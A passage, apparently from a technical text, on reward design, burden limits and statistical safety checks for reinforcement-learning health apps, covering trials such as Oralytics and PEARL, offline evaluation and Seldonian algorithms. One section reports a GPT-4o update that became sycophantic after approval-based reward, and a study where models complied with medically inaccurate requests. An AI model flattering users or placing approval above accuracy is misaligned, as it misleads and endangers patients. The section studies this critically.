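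If a trial shows that extra use does not improve health, designers who treat engagement as the objective would change nothing, while those who use it as a proxy for health would need a new reward. Those who set a minimum level of engagement as a guardrail could keep it, provided that patients still need the app to receive something that helps them.

### Three ways to limit burden

The simplest limit is a penalty on each prompt. A constant penalty does not reflect how many prompts the patient has already received, so designers may make the penalty rise with the number of recent prompts.

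A cap is a hard limit, such as five prompts a week. It guarantees that patients won't receive more than that, but the software then has to save prompts for the moments when they help most. A bandit does not plan ahead, so it could send all five by Wednesday and have none left if the patient struggles at the weekend.

Burden can also be a guardrail metric. Staff watch the number of prompts per patient, or how many patients switch off notifications, and step in when the figure looks wrong. This can catch problems the designers did not foresee, but only after patients have borne the burden.

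Most systems measure burden by counting prompts, because this requires nothing from the patient. The count is a rough measure of harm, since it includes both reminders that may be welcome and those that arrive at a bad time, such as during a funeral. Asking patients how burdened they feel would be more accurate but would add to the burden.

### A patient who recovers and a patient who cannot stop checking

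Engagement can be a misleading measure of a patient's health. A patient who recovers may stop opening the app because she no longer needs it, while one who is anxious about his health may open it dozens of times a day.

| Role of the measure | Recovers and stops opening the app | Opens it constantly from anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement as objective | Scores as a failure | Scores as the best patient |
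| Engagement as proxy | Reward falls although health has improved | Reward rises although health may be worse |
| Engagement as floor | Counts towards a breach | Meets the floor easily |
| Penalty on prompts | Discourages reminders that bring little benefit | Does not affect openings he starts himself |
| Cap on prompts | Limits the reminders but may not stop them | Does not affect openings he starts himself |
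| Metric watched by staff | Staff can ask why she left | Staff can notice if they look for high use as well as low |

A bandit rewarded for app openings compares how often a patient opens the app with and without a prompt, so if a recovered patient ignores every prompt, it learns to stop sending them. A more serious problem arises when the software or its developers use this reward to compare whole policies. If patients open the app daily until they recover, a policy that cures them in 4 weeks earns 28 openings and one that takes 12 weeks earns 84, so the reward favours the slower cure.

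Designers can correct the floor by excluding patients who leave because they are well. To identify them, designers need an exit question or a health measure from outside the app. Some patients will leave without providing either, and designers can't tell whether those patients recovered or were harmed.

For the anxious patient, designers can stop rewarding the recommender for use beyond a helpful level, for example by counting days of use instead of openings. This removes the reward for encouraging repeated checking, but the measure no longer distinguishes him from a diligent patient who opens the app once a day. Staff therefore need an alert for unusually high use and a way to ask the patient about it. In an app that treats health anxiety, less checking may even be the goal.

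### How Oralytics penalised prompts

Oralytics, the toothbrushing app introduced earlier, rewards a health behaviour and treats burden as a penalty. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a brushing session as

$$Q=\min(B-P,\ 180),$$

where $B$ is the number of seconds the person brushes and $P$ is the number of seconds they press too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the ceiling of 180 keeps the software from gaining by encouraging people to brush too much. The reward is $R=Q-C$, where $C$ is a cost that applies only when the app sends a prompt.

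The cost stands in for planning. If the software could plan ahead, it would send a prompt only when

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\text{prompt}]-\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\text{none}]\;>\;\mathbb{E}[V^{*}(S')\mid\text{none}]-\mathbb{E}[V^{*}(S')\mid\text{prompt}],$$

where $S'$ is the patient's next state and $V^{*}$ is the most future brushing the software could obtain from there. The left side is the extra brushing now, and the right side is the later brushing lost because the patient tires of prompts. A bandit treats the right side as zero. The researchers expected too little data to learn it, with only 140 noisy decisions per person, so they replaced it with a rule:

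$$C=\xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar B>111\text{ and }\bar A>0.5]+\xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A>0.8].$$

Here $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the previous week and $\bar A$ is the share of decisions that led to a prompt, with recent days counting more in both. The weights $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are in seconds of brushing. The first term protects people who already brush well, since the team thought prompts were more likely to annoy them. The second protects anyone prompted on more than about 80% of recent occasions.

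The team planned to set both weights to 100. A prompt to a good brusher who had received prompts on 60% of recent occasions would then carry a penalty of 100 seconds, or 200 seconds at 90%. For a poor brusher, the penalty would be zero at 60% and 100 seconds at 90%.

Trella and colleagues chose these values by simulating 72 users 100 times for each pair of weights. They judged each pair by the brushing it produced, without subtracting the penalty, both on average and for the user at the 25th percentile. The penalty therefore exists to increase total brushing, and it protects patients from annoyance only to the extent that annoyance reduces brushing.

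Setting both weights to zero gave the worst result in every simulated environment, but this is weak evidence for a penalty because the simulator's design nearly guaranteed it. Simulated users became less responsive when they crossed the same thresholds where the penalty starts, namely 111 seconds of brushing with prompts half the time, or prompts 80% of the time. Their responsiveness fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its original level, depending on the environment. The brushing data came from 13 people who had never received prompts, so the team also had to assume how much prompts would help. The simulation is useful for choosing a weight if those assumptions hold, but it cannot show when real patients tire of prompts.

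The best weights also depended on which users were considered. For the user at the 25th percentile, the best value of $\xi_1$ was zero, because people who brush poorly rarely qualify for the protection given to good brushers. The team set both weights to 100 as a compromise between average and worse-off users, and intended to reconsider them as more data arrived.

### What happened in the Oralytics trial

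The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Its registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists a primary aim about brushing and a secondary aim about engagement. The algorithm used app opening as information about the patient but did not include it in the reward.

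In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. They analysed 72 of the 79 participants, because a software fault had spoiled the records of the other seven. For each of 16 patient states, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no advantage in that state, then checked whether the real algorithm's estimates differed clearly from the simulated ones.

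The evidence that prompts helped seemed genuine for evenings when the person had averaged about 28 seconds of brushing, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The algorithm had learned that prompts did not help on mornings when the person brushed for about 100 seconds and had opened the app the day before. An apparent benefit among poor brushers in the morning was probably due to chance.

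These findings concern what the algorithm learned and do not show how much more patients brushed because of it. The paper leaves the trial's planned primary analysis to later work. Its estimates of a prompt's advantage come from the penalised reward, so they may mix the prompt's effect on brushing with the designers' penalty.

*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about burden. The study divided each day into a morning and an evening window and examined 69 participants, after excluding ten whose devices did not synchronise properly. The app sent prompts in 34.3% of windows, or about five a week per person. The recent share of prompts was about 45% or lower at three quarters of decisions, so if the trial kept the planned thresholds, the penalty could have applied to at most a quarter of them.

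Many prompts came at the wrong time. The app sent them at fixed times that participants had chosen before the trial. Of 3,319 prompts, 1,808 fell in a window that also contained brushing, and in 47.6% of those windows the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. Only about 950 prompts, or 29% of the total, came before a brushing session in the same window. The penalty could not correct this because it counts a late prompt the same as a timely one.

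Gullapalli and colleagues then built a model that predicts when each person will brush and sends the prompt earlier when the prediction is uncertain. They are using it in a follow-up trial. The first 20 participants brushed within three hours of 58.8% of the model's prompt times, compared with 48.8% of the times they had chosen themselves. Within one hour, the model did worse (19.1% compared with 26.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Better timing may make prompts less annoying and more effective, but these figures measure only the timing. The follow-up trial will compare brushing over 19 weeks between people with and without the personalised coaching, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*.

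Oralytics also kept the probability of a prompt between 20% and 80%, mainly so that researchers could compare occasions with and without one. With the lower bound, a patient whom prompts never helped would still get an average of 28 of them over the study. Staff also checked for unreasonably few or many prompts. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that these checks never found a problem.

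A safeguard against network failures could still have increased the burden on patients who had recovered. Every morning the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days, but the app downloaded it only when the person opened the app. The saved schedule followed the learned policy for two weeks and then sent prompts at random half the time. Someone who stopped opening the app could go from being prompted the usual 34% of the time to 50%, because the fallback worked the same way whether the network had failed or the person had stopped opening the app.

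### Rewarding app use to reduce salt and cannabis

LowSalt4Life 2 is a randomised trial that aims to reduce sodium intake among adults receiving treatment for high blood pressure, but its algorithm receives a reward when a participant opens the app. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice of reward.

The trial compares the app alone with the app plus notifications that can arrive when a participant enters a restaurant or grocery store. For the first two months, participants in the notification group get one on 80% of these visits. Half of them then switch to a bandit that learns when to notify. Its reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes, and 0 otherwise.

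The researchers could not measure salt intake soon enough after each visit. Laboratory tests were impractical, no sensor detects low-salt choices, and asking participants after every visit would have burdened them too much and produced unreliable answers. The researchers therefore accepted a weaker reward, partly to spare participants more questions. They chose a 30-minute window to allow time for a response without counting too many unrelated openings.

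Gonzalez and colleagues expect app opens to fail as a proxy late in the study. Early on, participants are not used to looking for low-salt food, so opening the app is a reasonable sign that they are trying. By the last month, a successful participant may choose well without the app. The algorithm could then send that person too few reminders, even if reminders would still help them keep the habit. This mistake is mild for someone who already chooses well, and the team accepted it because participants might be tired of notifications by then.

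The reward has a second weakness at the start of the study. Notifications make the app easy to open, so the algorithm can rate them as effective even if people glance at the screen and order the same meal. The paper's simulations cannot detect this because they also score the algorithms by app openings. In those tests, which did not measure salt intake, a flexible model did much better than a simple one when the effect of notifications varied with the situation, and somewhat worse when it did not. The researchers plan to examine after the trial whether the proxy was suitable, and they suggest adding a penalty for sending messages in future versions.

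Several practical problems limited how much the algorithm could learn about each person. Participants were likely to make only two to four relevant visits a week, which gives 16 to 32 decisions in eight weeks. Fitting the model took so much computation that the team updated it only twice per participant, after two and four months. The most complex version took more than 14 days per simulation. Some situations were also missing from the early data. If recruitment started in summer, the algorithm would have no records from cold weather, so it would use the probability for cool weather or average over the other conditions. These compromises keep the software running, but an algorithm that updates every two months would be slow to detect that a participant had stopped needing reminders.

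MiWaves, a 30-day app to help young adults use less cannabis, relies on a similar proxy. Its reward runs from 0 to 3 and rises with engagement, on the assumption that people who complete the app's check-ins and use its suggestions will use less cannabis. The software uses participants' reports of recent cannabis use only to describe their current state. A participant who reports daily use could therefore produce a higher reward than one who has quit and stopped reporting. MiWaves did have a stronger check on burden than Oralytics. According to Trella and colleagues, its software automatically checked whether the number of prompts for each participant over seven days was unreasonable.

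### Do people who use an app more get healthier?

Sweetch, a diabetes-prevention app that uses reinforcement learning to personalise its notifications, provides some evidence on the link between engagement and health. An earlier trial found the app no worse than a programme with human coaches. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) examined 151 people from the trial's app group who had results at 12 months.

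The third of participants who used the app most opened it on more than 175 days, and the third who used it least opened it on 49 days or fewer. The top third had 2.59 times the bottom third's odds of meeting the trial's combined target for reducing diabetes risk, and 3.31 times the odds of losing at least 5% of body weight. The middle third did not differ significantly from the bottom third on any outcome, and app use was not significantly linked with physical activity.

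These results do not justify rewarding an algorithm for app openings. Lalani and colleagues warn against reading the association as cause and effect, because more motivated people may both open the app and lose weight, and people who are losing weight may open the app to enjoy seeing their progress. In either case, a notification that produced more openings would not affect weight. Lalani and colleagues add that falling use may mean people have learned what they needed, and that notifications can influence people who never open the app.

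Of the 128 participants who answered a survey, 37 agreed that notifications had helped them reach their goals and 39 disagreed. Half said the digital scale had helped. A trial could test the proxy properly by randomising something that changes only how often people open the app, then measuring their weight or blood sugar months later.

### Trials that rewarded or measured behaviour

HeartSteps, REINFORCE and PEARL aimed to increase walking or medicine-taking, which are closer to health than app use is. HeartSteps also shows why burden needs attention. In its first trial, which lasted six weeks and had 44 participants, the app might send an activity suggestion at up to five points a day, using fixed probabilities and no learning. A suggestion increased steps in the next 30 minutes by about 14% on average, which was borderline statistically significant. The increase was about 66% at the start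 and faded over the study. A later version added a bandit and a term for the delayed effects of suggestions. As Trella and colleagues note, that term depended only on how many suggestions the person had received, whereas the Oralytics penalty also depends on how well the person is doing.

The REINFORCE trial randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes and poorly controlled blood sugar to personalised text messages or no messages for six months. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients took their medicine, and the algorithm used these records to choose which kind of message to send. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The control group received no messages, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of learning from that of reminders. Adherence is also a proximal outcome, and 60 people is a small sample for detecting a change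 in blood sugar.

PEARL is much larger and tests the learning more directly. It randomised 13,463 Fitbit users to no nudges, random nudges, nudges chosen by fixed rules or nudges chosen by reinforcement learning. After one month, the reinforcement learning group walked 296 more steps a day than the group without nudges and 218 more than the group with random ones. The gain over no nudges was about 5% of the starting average of about 5,600 steps, and by two months it had fallen to 210 steps. This is randomised evidence that learning which nudge to send can increase steps more than sending nudges at random, at least for a month. The main analysis covered 7,711 participants, just over half of those randomised. If nudges drove some people to stop wearing the device or sharing data, average steps among the rest would not show it, so a trial like this also needs to count who leaves each group.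 Two months of step counts also do not show an effect on heart disease or diabetes.

### User approval as a reward

Language models can be rewarded for another form of engagement, the user's approval of an answer. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The company launched the update after small-scale tests with users looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues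 asked five language models to tell patients to avoid a drug under one name and take the same drug under another. The models could match the two names, but some complied with every request. The study shows how readily a model can put compliance ahead of medical accuracy, though not that training on approval caused this. Rewarding a health coach for approval could teach it to reassure an anxious patient each time he asks, which could keep him coming back. It could also teach the coach to avoid telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital, if patients dislike hearing it. A sudden fall in approval can still warn staff that a coach has become rude or confusing, so ratings are more useful as a guardrail metric than as a reward.

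## Showing that a guardrail holds when harms are rare

A ceiling or penalty on harm guides training, but it does not show that the finished policy meets the limit. Training favours policies with low estimated harm, so it tends to select ones whose harm was underestimated by chance. Suppose the exercise app may cause at most 2 low-sugar events per 1,000 days, and training compares ten policies using 1,000 patient-days of data on each. If all ten actually cause an average of 3 events per 1,000 days, each still has a 42% chance of showing 2 or fewer, so at least one will almost certainly appear to meet the limit. Designers therefore need to check the chosen policy on data not used to choose it.

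### Estimating harm from old records

The easiest check is offline evaluation on past records. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to records that would have been more common under the new policy.

Suppose the old version of the app suggested a hard session on 20% of days and a walk on 80%. In 10,000 patient-days of records, the 2,000 days with hard sessions had 10 low-sugar events, and the 8,000 days with walks had 8. A new policy would suggest hard sessions on 60% of days and walks on 40%. Hard sessions would be three times as common, so each of those days gets a weight of 3. Walks would be half as common, so each of those days gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted total is $10\times3+8\times0.5=34$ events in 10,000 days, or 3.4 per 1,000, and the designers can reject the policy without trying it on anyone.

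When a record contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the ratios for each one:

$$w_i=\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A_t\mid S_t)},\qquad \hat J_C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the harm in record $i$. These products soon become very unequal. If the designers want to evaluate whole weeks, because one day's exercise affects the next, a week of seven hard sessions has a weight of 2,187 and a week of seven walks has a weight of 0.008. A few unusual weeks then determine the answer.

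The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single record has nearly all the weight. In the example, 10,000 separate days count as about 5,000, but 10,000 weeks count as only about 78. At 3.4 events per 1,000 days, 78 weeks would contain about two events, far too few to show that a policy meets a limit.

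Treatment in intensive care involves even longer sequences. The sepsis example in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) has a decision every four hours, so three days of treatment contain 18 decisions. If the new policy recommends a single dose at each decision, a record counts only if clinicians gave the recommended dose every time. Even if they had an independent 80% chance of agreeing with the policy at each decision, only 1.8% of the records would count.

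Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report these checks for 500 held-out patients. Their method uses estimated value to select among treatments that a language model suggests. They limited the ratio for any single decision to a factor of 20, which stops one decision from dominating the estimate but biases it.

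| Policy | Effective sample size, out of 500 | Decisions affected by the limit | Share of total weight on one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 500.0 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Random treatment | 1.0 | 0.84% | 99% |
| Learned neural network | 1.0 | 17.63% | Almost 100% |
| Language model alone | 2.1 | 88.89% | 63% |
| Language model with selection | 1.9 | 47.06% | 67% |

A weighted estimate for the selected policy would therefore depend mainly on what happened to one patient. Lee et al. present the figures as context, not as a test of their own estimator, fitted Q-evaluation. That method trains a model to predict the future reward of following the new policy from each state. It uses more of the records than weighting does, but the model has to extrapolate where clinicians rarely did what the new policy recommends.

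Large databases do not necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, compared with the 10% it cites as a common minimum. The researchers also estimated the policy's value with two methods. The estimates differed by 0.055, more than the 0.02 the researchers had set as the largest acceptable difference. After they adjusted the reward for confounding, the gap fell to 0.007.

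Agreement between the two methods is only partly reassuring, because both use the same records, and weighting corrects only for differences that the records contain. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked robust, and never recorded that impression, either method would make the drug look safer than it is.

The weights also depend on the probability of each past decision. An app such as Oralytics can log these probabilities, but researchers have to estimate the probability that a doctor would have chosen a given dose. In the exercise example, estimating the old share of hard sessions at 10% instead of 20% would raise the predicted harm from 3.4 events to 6.4. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that neural networks gave badly calibrated probabilities for sepsis treatment. A simple method based on the most similar past patients was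 better calibrated and led to better evaluations.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the evaluation. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of learning algorithms varied significantly with the metric and the definition of the problem, and random policies sometimes outperformed them.

One response is to stay close to past practice. *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, by Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, shows that weighted estimates are unreliable when the learned policy differs greatly from clinicians' behaviour. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) studies children on a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body. The unrestricted policy had a high estimated value but often disagreed with clinicians,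 while a policy that imitated clinicians had a lower value and disagreed less. A version that required a minimum amount of support in the data fell in between.

The study also combines value and disagreement in a single score, which is less useful. Disagreement makes an estimate less trustworthy, but it is not itself a harm, and a higher estimated value does not make up for a lack of evidence. For rare harms, offline evaluation is better at rejecting bad policies than at showing that good ones are safe.

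### The Seldonian method

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed building the check into the learning algorithm. They named such algorithms Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy the algorithm produces from them, $g$ is the amount by which that policy's harm exceeds the limit, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error.

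The user first defines the harm and chooses $\delta$. For the exercise app, each day might score 1 if the patient has a low-sugar event and 0 otherwise, with $\delta$ set at 5%. The user has to recognise a harmful event but does not need to know which policies cause it.

The algorithm then divides the data into two parts. It uses the first part to find a single candidate policy that it predicts will earn a high reward and pass a test on the second part. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm, with a 5% chance that the true harm is higher. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the current policy stays in use.

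A lucky result in the first part of the data does not help the candidate in the second. But the designers must use the held-out data only once. If they kept adjusting the policy and retesting it, they would again be selecting for luck. With a 5% chance of passing each time, a harmful policy would have a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

The method of calculating the bound matters a great deal when harms are rare. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the data are independent and fall within a known range, so it is very cautious. For a harm signal of 0 or 1, it adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed rate. Reducing this margin to 1 event per 1,000 patient-days would take about 1.5 million patient-days.

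Student's t-test needs much less data, but it relies on an approximation, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it quasi-Seldonian. The approximation can fail badly when the data contain no events, because the measured variation is then zero and so is the t-test's upper bound. A policy that causes 5 events per 1,000 days has a 61% chance of causing none in 100 days, in which case it would pass the test as harmless. When the data come from patients on the new policy and record harm as yes or no, designers should use an exact binomial bound instead.

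### The insulin experiment and what followed

Thomas and colleagues tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The software adjusted a bolus calculator, which works out how much insulin to inject before a meal:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}+\frac{\text{glucose}-108}{CF}.$$

Here $CR$ is the carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and $CF$ is the fall in glucose expected from one unit. The researchers assumed that a physician had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for $CR$ and 10 to 15 for $CF$. Each day, the simulated patient ate three meals of random size at random times and used a random pair of settings from this range. Using these records, the algorithm could narrow the range to one of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of the original size.

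The reward penalised glucose above or below the target of 108 mg/dL, and the penalty was twice as large below the target as at the same distance above it. The harm signal counted only glucose below the target. With 95% confidence, a new range could not produce more harm than the original.

This experiment had only 27 candidates, so the algorithm tested all of them on the same records and did not hold out any data. It divided the 5% chance of error among the tests, which left about 0.18% for each. It then chose the candidate with the highest estimated reward from those that passed.

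The researchers ran the simulation 200 times with between 5 days and a year of data, and compared the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with a similar one that had no safety test. When data were scarce, the algorithm without the test often chose settings that increased low blood sugar, even though its reward penalised low readings. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm did not do so in any run. It sometimes returned a new range after one month of data and always did after about five months.

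The safety test caused little delay. By about 75 days, the ordinary algorithm was safe in at least 95% of runs, and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was often returning solutions. In another test, on ten simulated adults, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's probability of increasing the specified harm stayed well below 5%.

In other versions of the experiment, changing the definition of harm changed the result. When the harm signal was time spent below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because fewer readings contributed to the signal. When the signal was time spent above 180 mg/dL, the algorithm returned "no solution found" every time. That was correct, because each of the 27 options would have either increased high readings or lowered the expected reward.

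This simulation was a strong demonstration of the method, but it set a low standard for safety. The physician's range included settings that caused frequent hypoglycaemia, and the simulated patient used them while the data accumulated. A new range passed if it was no worse than that mix of settings. A real patient would need a safer starting range, which would leave less room for improvement and make any improvement harder to detect.

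A later tutorial, Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, repeats the exercise with a different simulated patient and holds out half the data for the safety test. In 100 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that broke the limit. It began to return policies with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial. An ordinary algorithm sometimes returned a policy that broke the limit, even with as much as 100 days of data.

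The tutorial also used 5,000 simulated days to measure the harm of the original settings, then treated the result as a known limit. One real patient would need almost 14 years to supply that many days. The first version of the tutorial's algorithm overfitted, shrinking its range of settings until the range contained only a few days of data. The developers prevented this by keeping the size of the range constant.

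Research since 2019 has addressed some of the original method's assumptions. The Seldonian Toolkit lists work on conditions that change over time, populations with different demographics, and deliberately corrupted data. Other projects have reduced the amount of data required and produced machine-checked proofs. The list includes no trial on patients.

### What the guarantee means

The 5% refers to data sets, not patients. If researchers repeated the whole procedure on many data sets, at most 5% of the repetitions would return a policy that broke the limit.

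Even with this guarantee, a policy that passes can have much less than a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose the algorithm returns a new policy in only 10% of repetitions, and half of those policies are harmful. It meets the guarantee because it returns a harmful policy only 5% of the time, but half of the policies that pass still break the limit. This is especially likely when most candidates are harmful and the test has little power to recognise the safe ones.

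The calculation also assumes that future patients and conditions will resemble those in the data. A bolus calculator tested in winter may be unsafe in summer if the patient becomes more active. Importance weighting also requires that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address harms the user never considered.

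### Non-inferiority margins in trials

A trial on patients avoids the problem of weighting old records, but it can still give false reassurance. A small trial will usually find no significant increase in harm even when harm has increased, and teams often conclude from that result that the new version is safe.

The non-inferiority test described earlier reverses the burden of proof. If the margin $M$ is the largest acceptable increase in harm, the new policy passes only if the upper confidence bound on the increase is below $M$:

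$$(\hat h_{\text{new}}-\hat h_{\text{old}})+1.645\,\text{SE}<M,$$

where $\hat h$ is the observed rate of harm, SE is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound.

Suppose the margin is 1 extra low-sugar event per 1,000 patient-days. In a trial with 10,000 patient-days in each group, the old app has 20 events and the new one has 22. The difference is 0.2 per 1,000 patient-days, which is far from statistically significant. But the upper bound on the difference is about 1.3, so the new app fails. At the same rates with 20,000 patient-days in each group, the bound would fall to 0.95 and the app would pass.

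If both versions really cause 2 events per 1,000 patient-days, the trial needs about 34,000 patient-days in each group to give the new version a 90% chance of passing. Halving the margin would quadruple that number, so designers may be tempted to choose a margin that suits their budget.

Designers should first convert the margin, the increase in harm they would accept, into a yearly number of extra events. With 10,000 users, 1 extra event per 1,000 patient-days would mean 3,650 extra events a year. Clinicians and patients can then judge whether the new version's expected benefit justifies that risk. If each release only has to be almost as safe as the previous one, five releases in a row could each add 0.5 events per 1,000 patient-days and still pass, for a total increase of 2.5. Designers can prevent this by comparing every release with the same original standard.

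### How little a trial without events proves

Some harms are so rare that a trial may record none. If each patient-day independently has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of no events in $n$ days is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the harm rate is below 1 event per 1,000 days therefore takes about 3,000 days without an event. If one event occurs, it takes about 4,700 days, and if two occur, about 6,300. For a limit of 1 event per 100,000 days, which might suit an event that needs emergency treatment, the trial would need 300,000 event-free days, such as 1,000 patients followed for 300 days each.

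These are minimum figures, and a safe policy can easily fail the test. A policy that causes 0.5 events per 1,000 patient-days, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 patient-days without an event. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the designers would need about 26,000 patient-days and would have to allow up to 17 events.

The same arithmetic applies to small groups in hospital records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes software that compares each patient with 100 similar ones and considers twelve treatment plans. The advice to clinicians refers to the 100 patients, but on average only about eight of them would have received each plan. Even if all eight survived, the true death rate on that plan could be as high as 31%.

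Days from the same patient are usually correlated, so they provide less information than the formula assumes. Suppose 2% of patients have 50 events per 1,000 days and the others have none, for an average of 1 per 1,000. A trial of 3,000 patients for one day each has a 5% chance of recording no events, as intended. If the same 3,000 patient-days come from 100 patients for 30 days each, that chance rises to about 20%. With ten patients for 300 days each it is 82%, because the trial will probably include none of the vulnerable patients.

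If each patient is followed for 30 days, the designers would need about 190 patients, or 5,700 event-free days, to bring the chance back down to 5%. Recruiting more patients is therefore better than following the same ones for longer, unless the harm takes time to develop. Designers can also recruit extra patients from groups known to be at high risk and analyse them separately.

### Testing several guardrails at once

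A health app may have separate guardrails for low blood sugar, injuries, distress, missed medicine and patients leaving the app. Suppose each non-inferiority test has 90% power, which means that it passes a harmless policy 90% of the time. If the tests are independent and the policy must pass all five, a harmless policy succeeds only

$$0.9^5\approx 59\%$$

of the time. The guardrails would block about two in five harmless improvements purely by chance. If the results are positively correlated, the chance of passing all five is higher, but it can never exceed 90%.

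To restore overall power to 90%, each test needs about 97.9% power. With the same margins and error rates, this requires about 58% more patients. Loosening the margins could also achieve this, but it would allow more harm.

When a policy must pass several tests before release, designers do not need to make each test stricter. A policy that causes too much low blood sugar has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that harm, and requiring four more tests can only lower its chance of release. The insulin experiment, by contrast, tested 27 policies and could return any that passed, so each extra candidate added another chance of returning an unsafe policy.

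The simplest remedy is to test fewer measures statistically. Programmers can check hard limits in simulation, which leaves the trial's limited data for risks that depend on how patients respond.

### Early warnings or the harm itself

An early-warning measure can make a trial feasible. Suppose patients have a mild low reading once every 10 days on average and need emergency help once every 10,000 days. To rule out a 50% increase with 90% power, a trial would need about 700 patient-days in each group if it tested the mild readings and about 700,000 if it tested the emergencies. Waiting for enough emergencies would also expose more patients to a bad policy.

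However, a policy can improve the early-warning measure and still make the serious harm worse. If the app moved hard sessions from the morning to the evening, patients might have fewer mild lows during the day but more severe ones at night, when they are asleep and cannot treat them. A test that counted only daytime readings would pass this policy. The risk is greatest when the software was trained on the same measure, because it may have learned to lower the measure without reducing the serious harm.

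Designers should choose a measure based on how closely it is linked to the harm. A glucose reading below 54 mg/dL is rarer than one below 70, but it is closer to the emergency they want to prevent. The severity-weighted signal in the insulin experiment is another compromise, which includes mildly low readings to provide more data but gives deeper lows more weight. Designers still need to count the emergencies themselves, whichever of these measures they use.

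For most health apps, designers should test an early warning sign of harm before release and claim only what that test supports. They can then increase the number of patients in stages, using the upper bound on the rate of serious harm from each stage to set the size of the next. For example, after 3,000 days without a serious event, the true rate could still be 1 per 1,000 days, so 30 serious events could occur in a second stage of 30,000 days. If that is unacceptable, the second stage should be smaller.

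## What guardrails cost in patient outcomes

Even a guardrail that the recommender never violates can leave patients worse off if it blocks treatment that would have helped them. A guardrail can also leave patients' health unchanged or improve it. The effect depends on which recommendations the guardrail changes and how well the reward represents health.

### Three possible effects

In the exercise app, daily hard sessions cause 5 low-sugar events per 1,000 days. A ceiling of 6 therefore doesn't reduce activity, but it also doesn't protect anyone unless the risks rise later. A ceiling of 2 limits the hard sessions and cuts the added activity from 16 minutes a day to 11.5. If activity were all that mattered, patients would lose more than a quarter of the benefit.

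However, the reward leaves out how a low affects the patient, so a limit may correct for this omission. The table uses the earlier quality-of-life figures, in which an extra active minute a day adds half a day of full health over 1,000 days. An event subtracts 0.2 days, or 2 days if the fear of another lingers. The net gains are in days of full health over 1,000 days.

| Ceiling on events per 1,000 days | Active minutes added per day | Net gain if an event costs 0.2 days | Net gain if an event costs 2 days |
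|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
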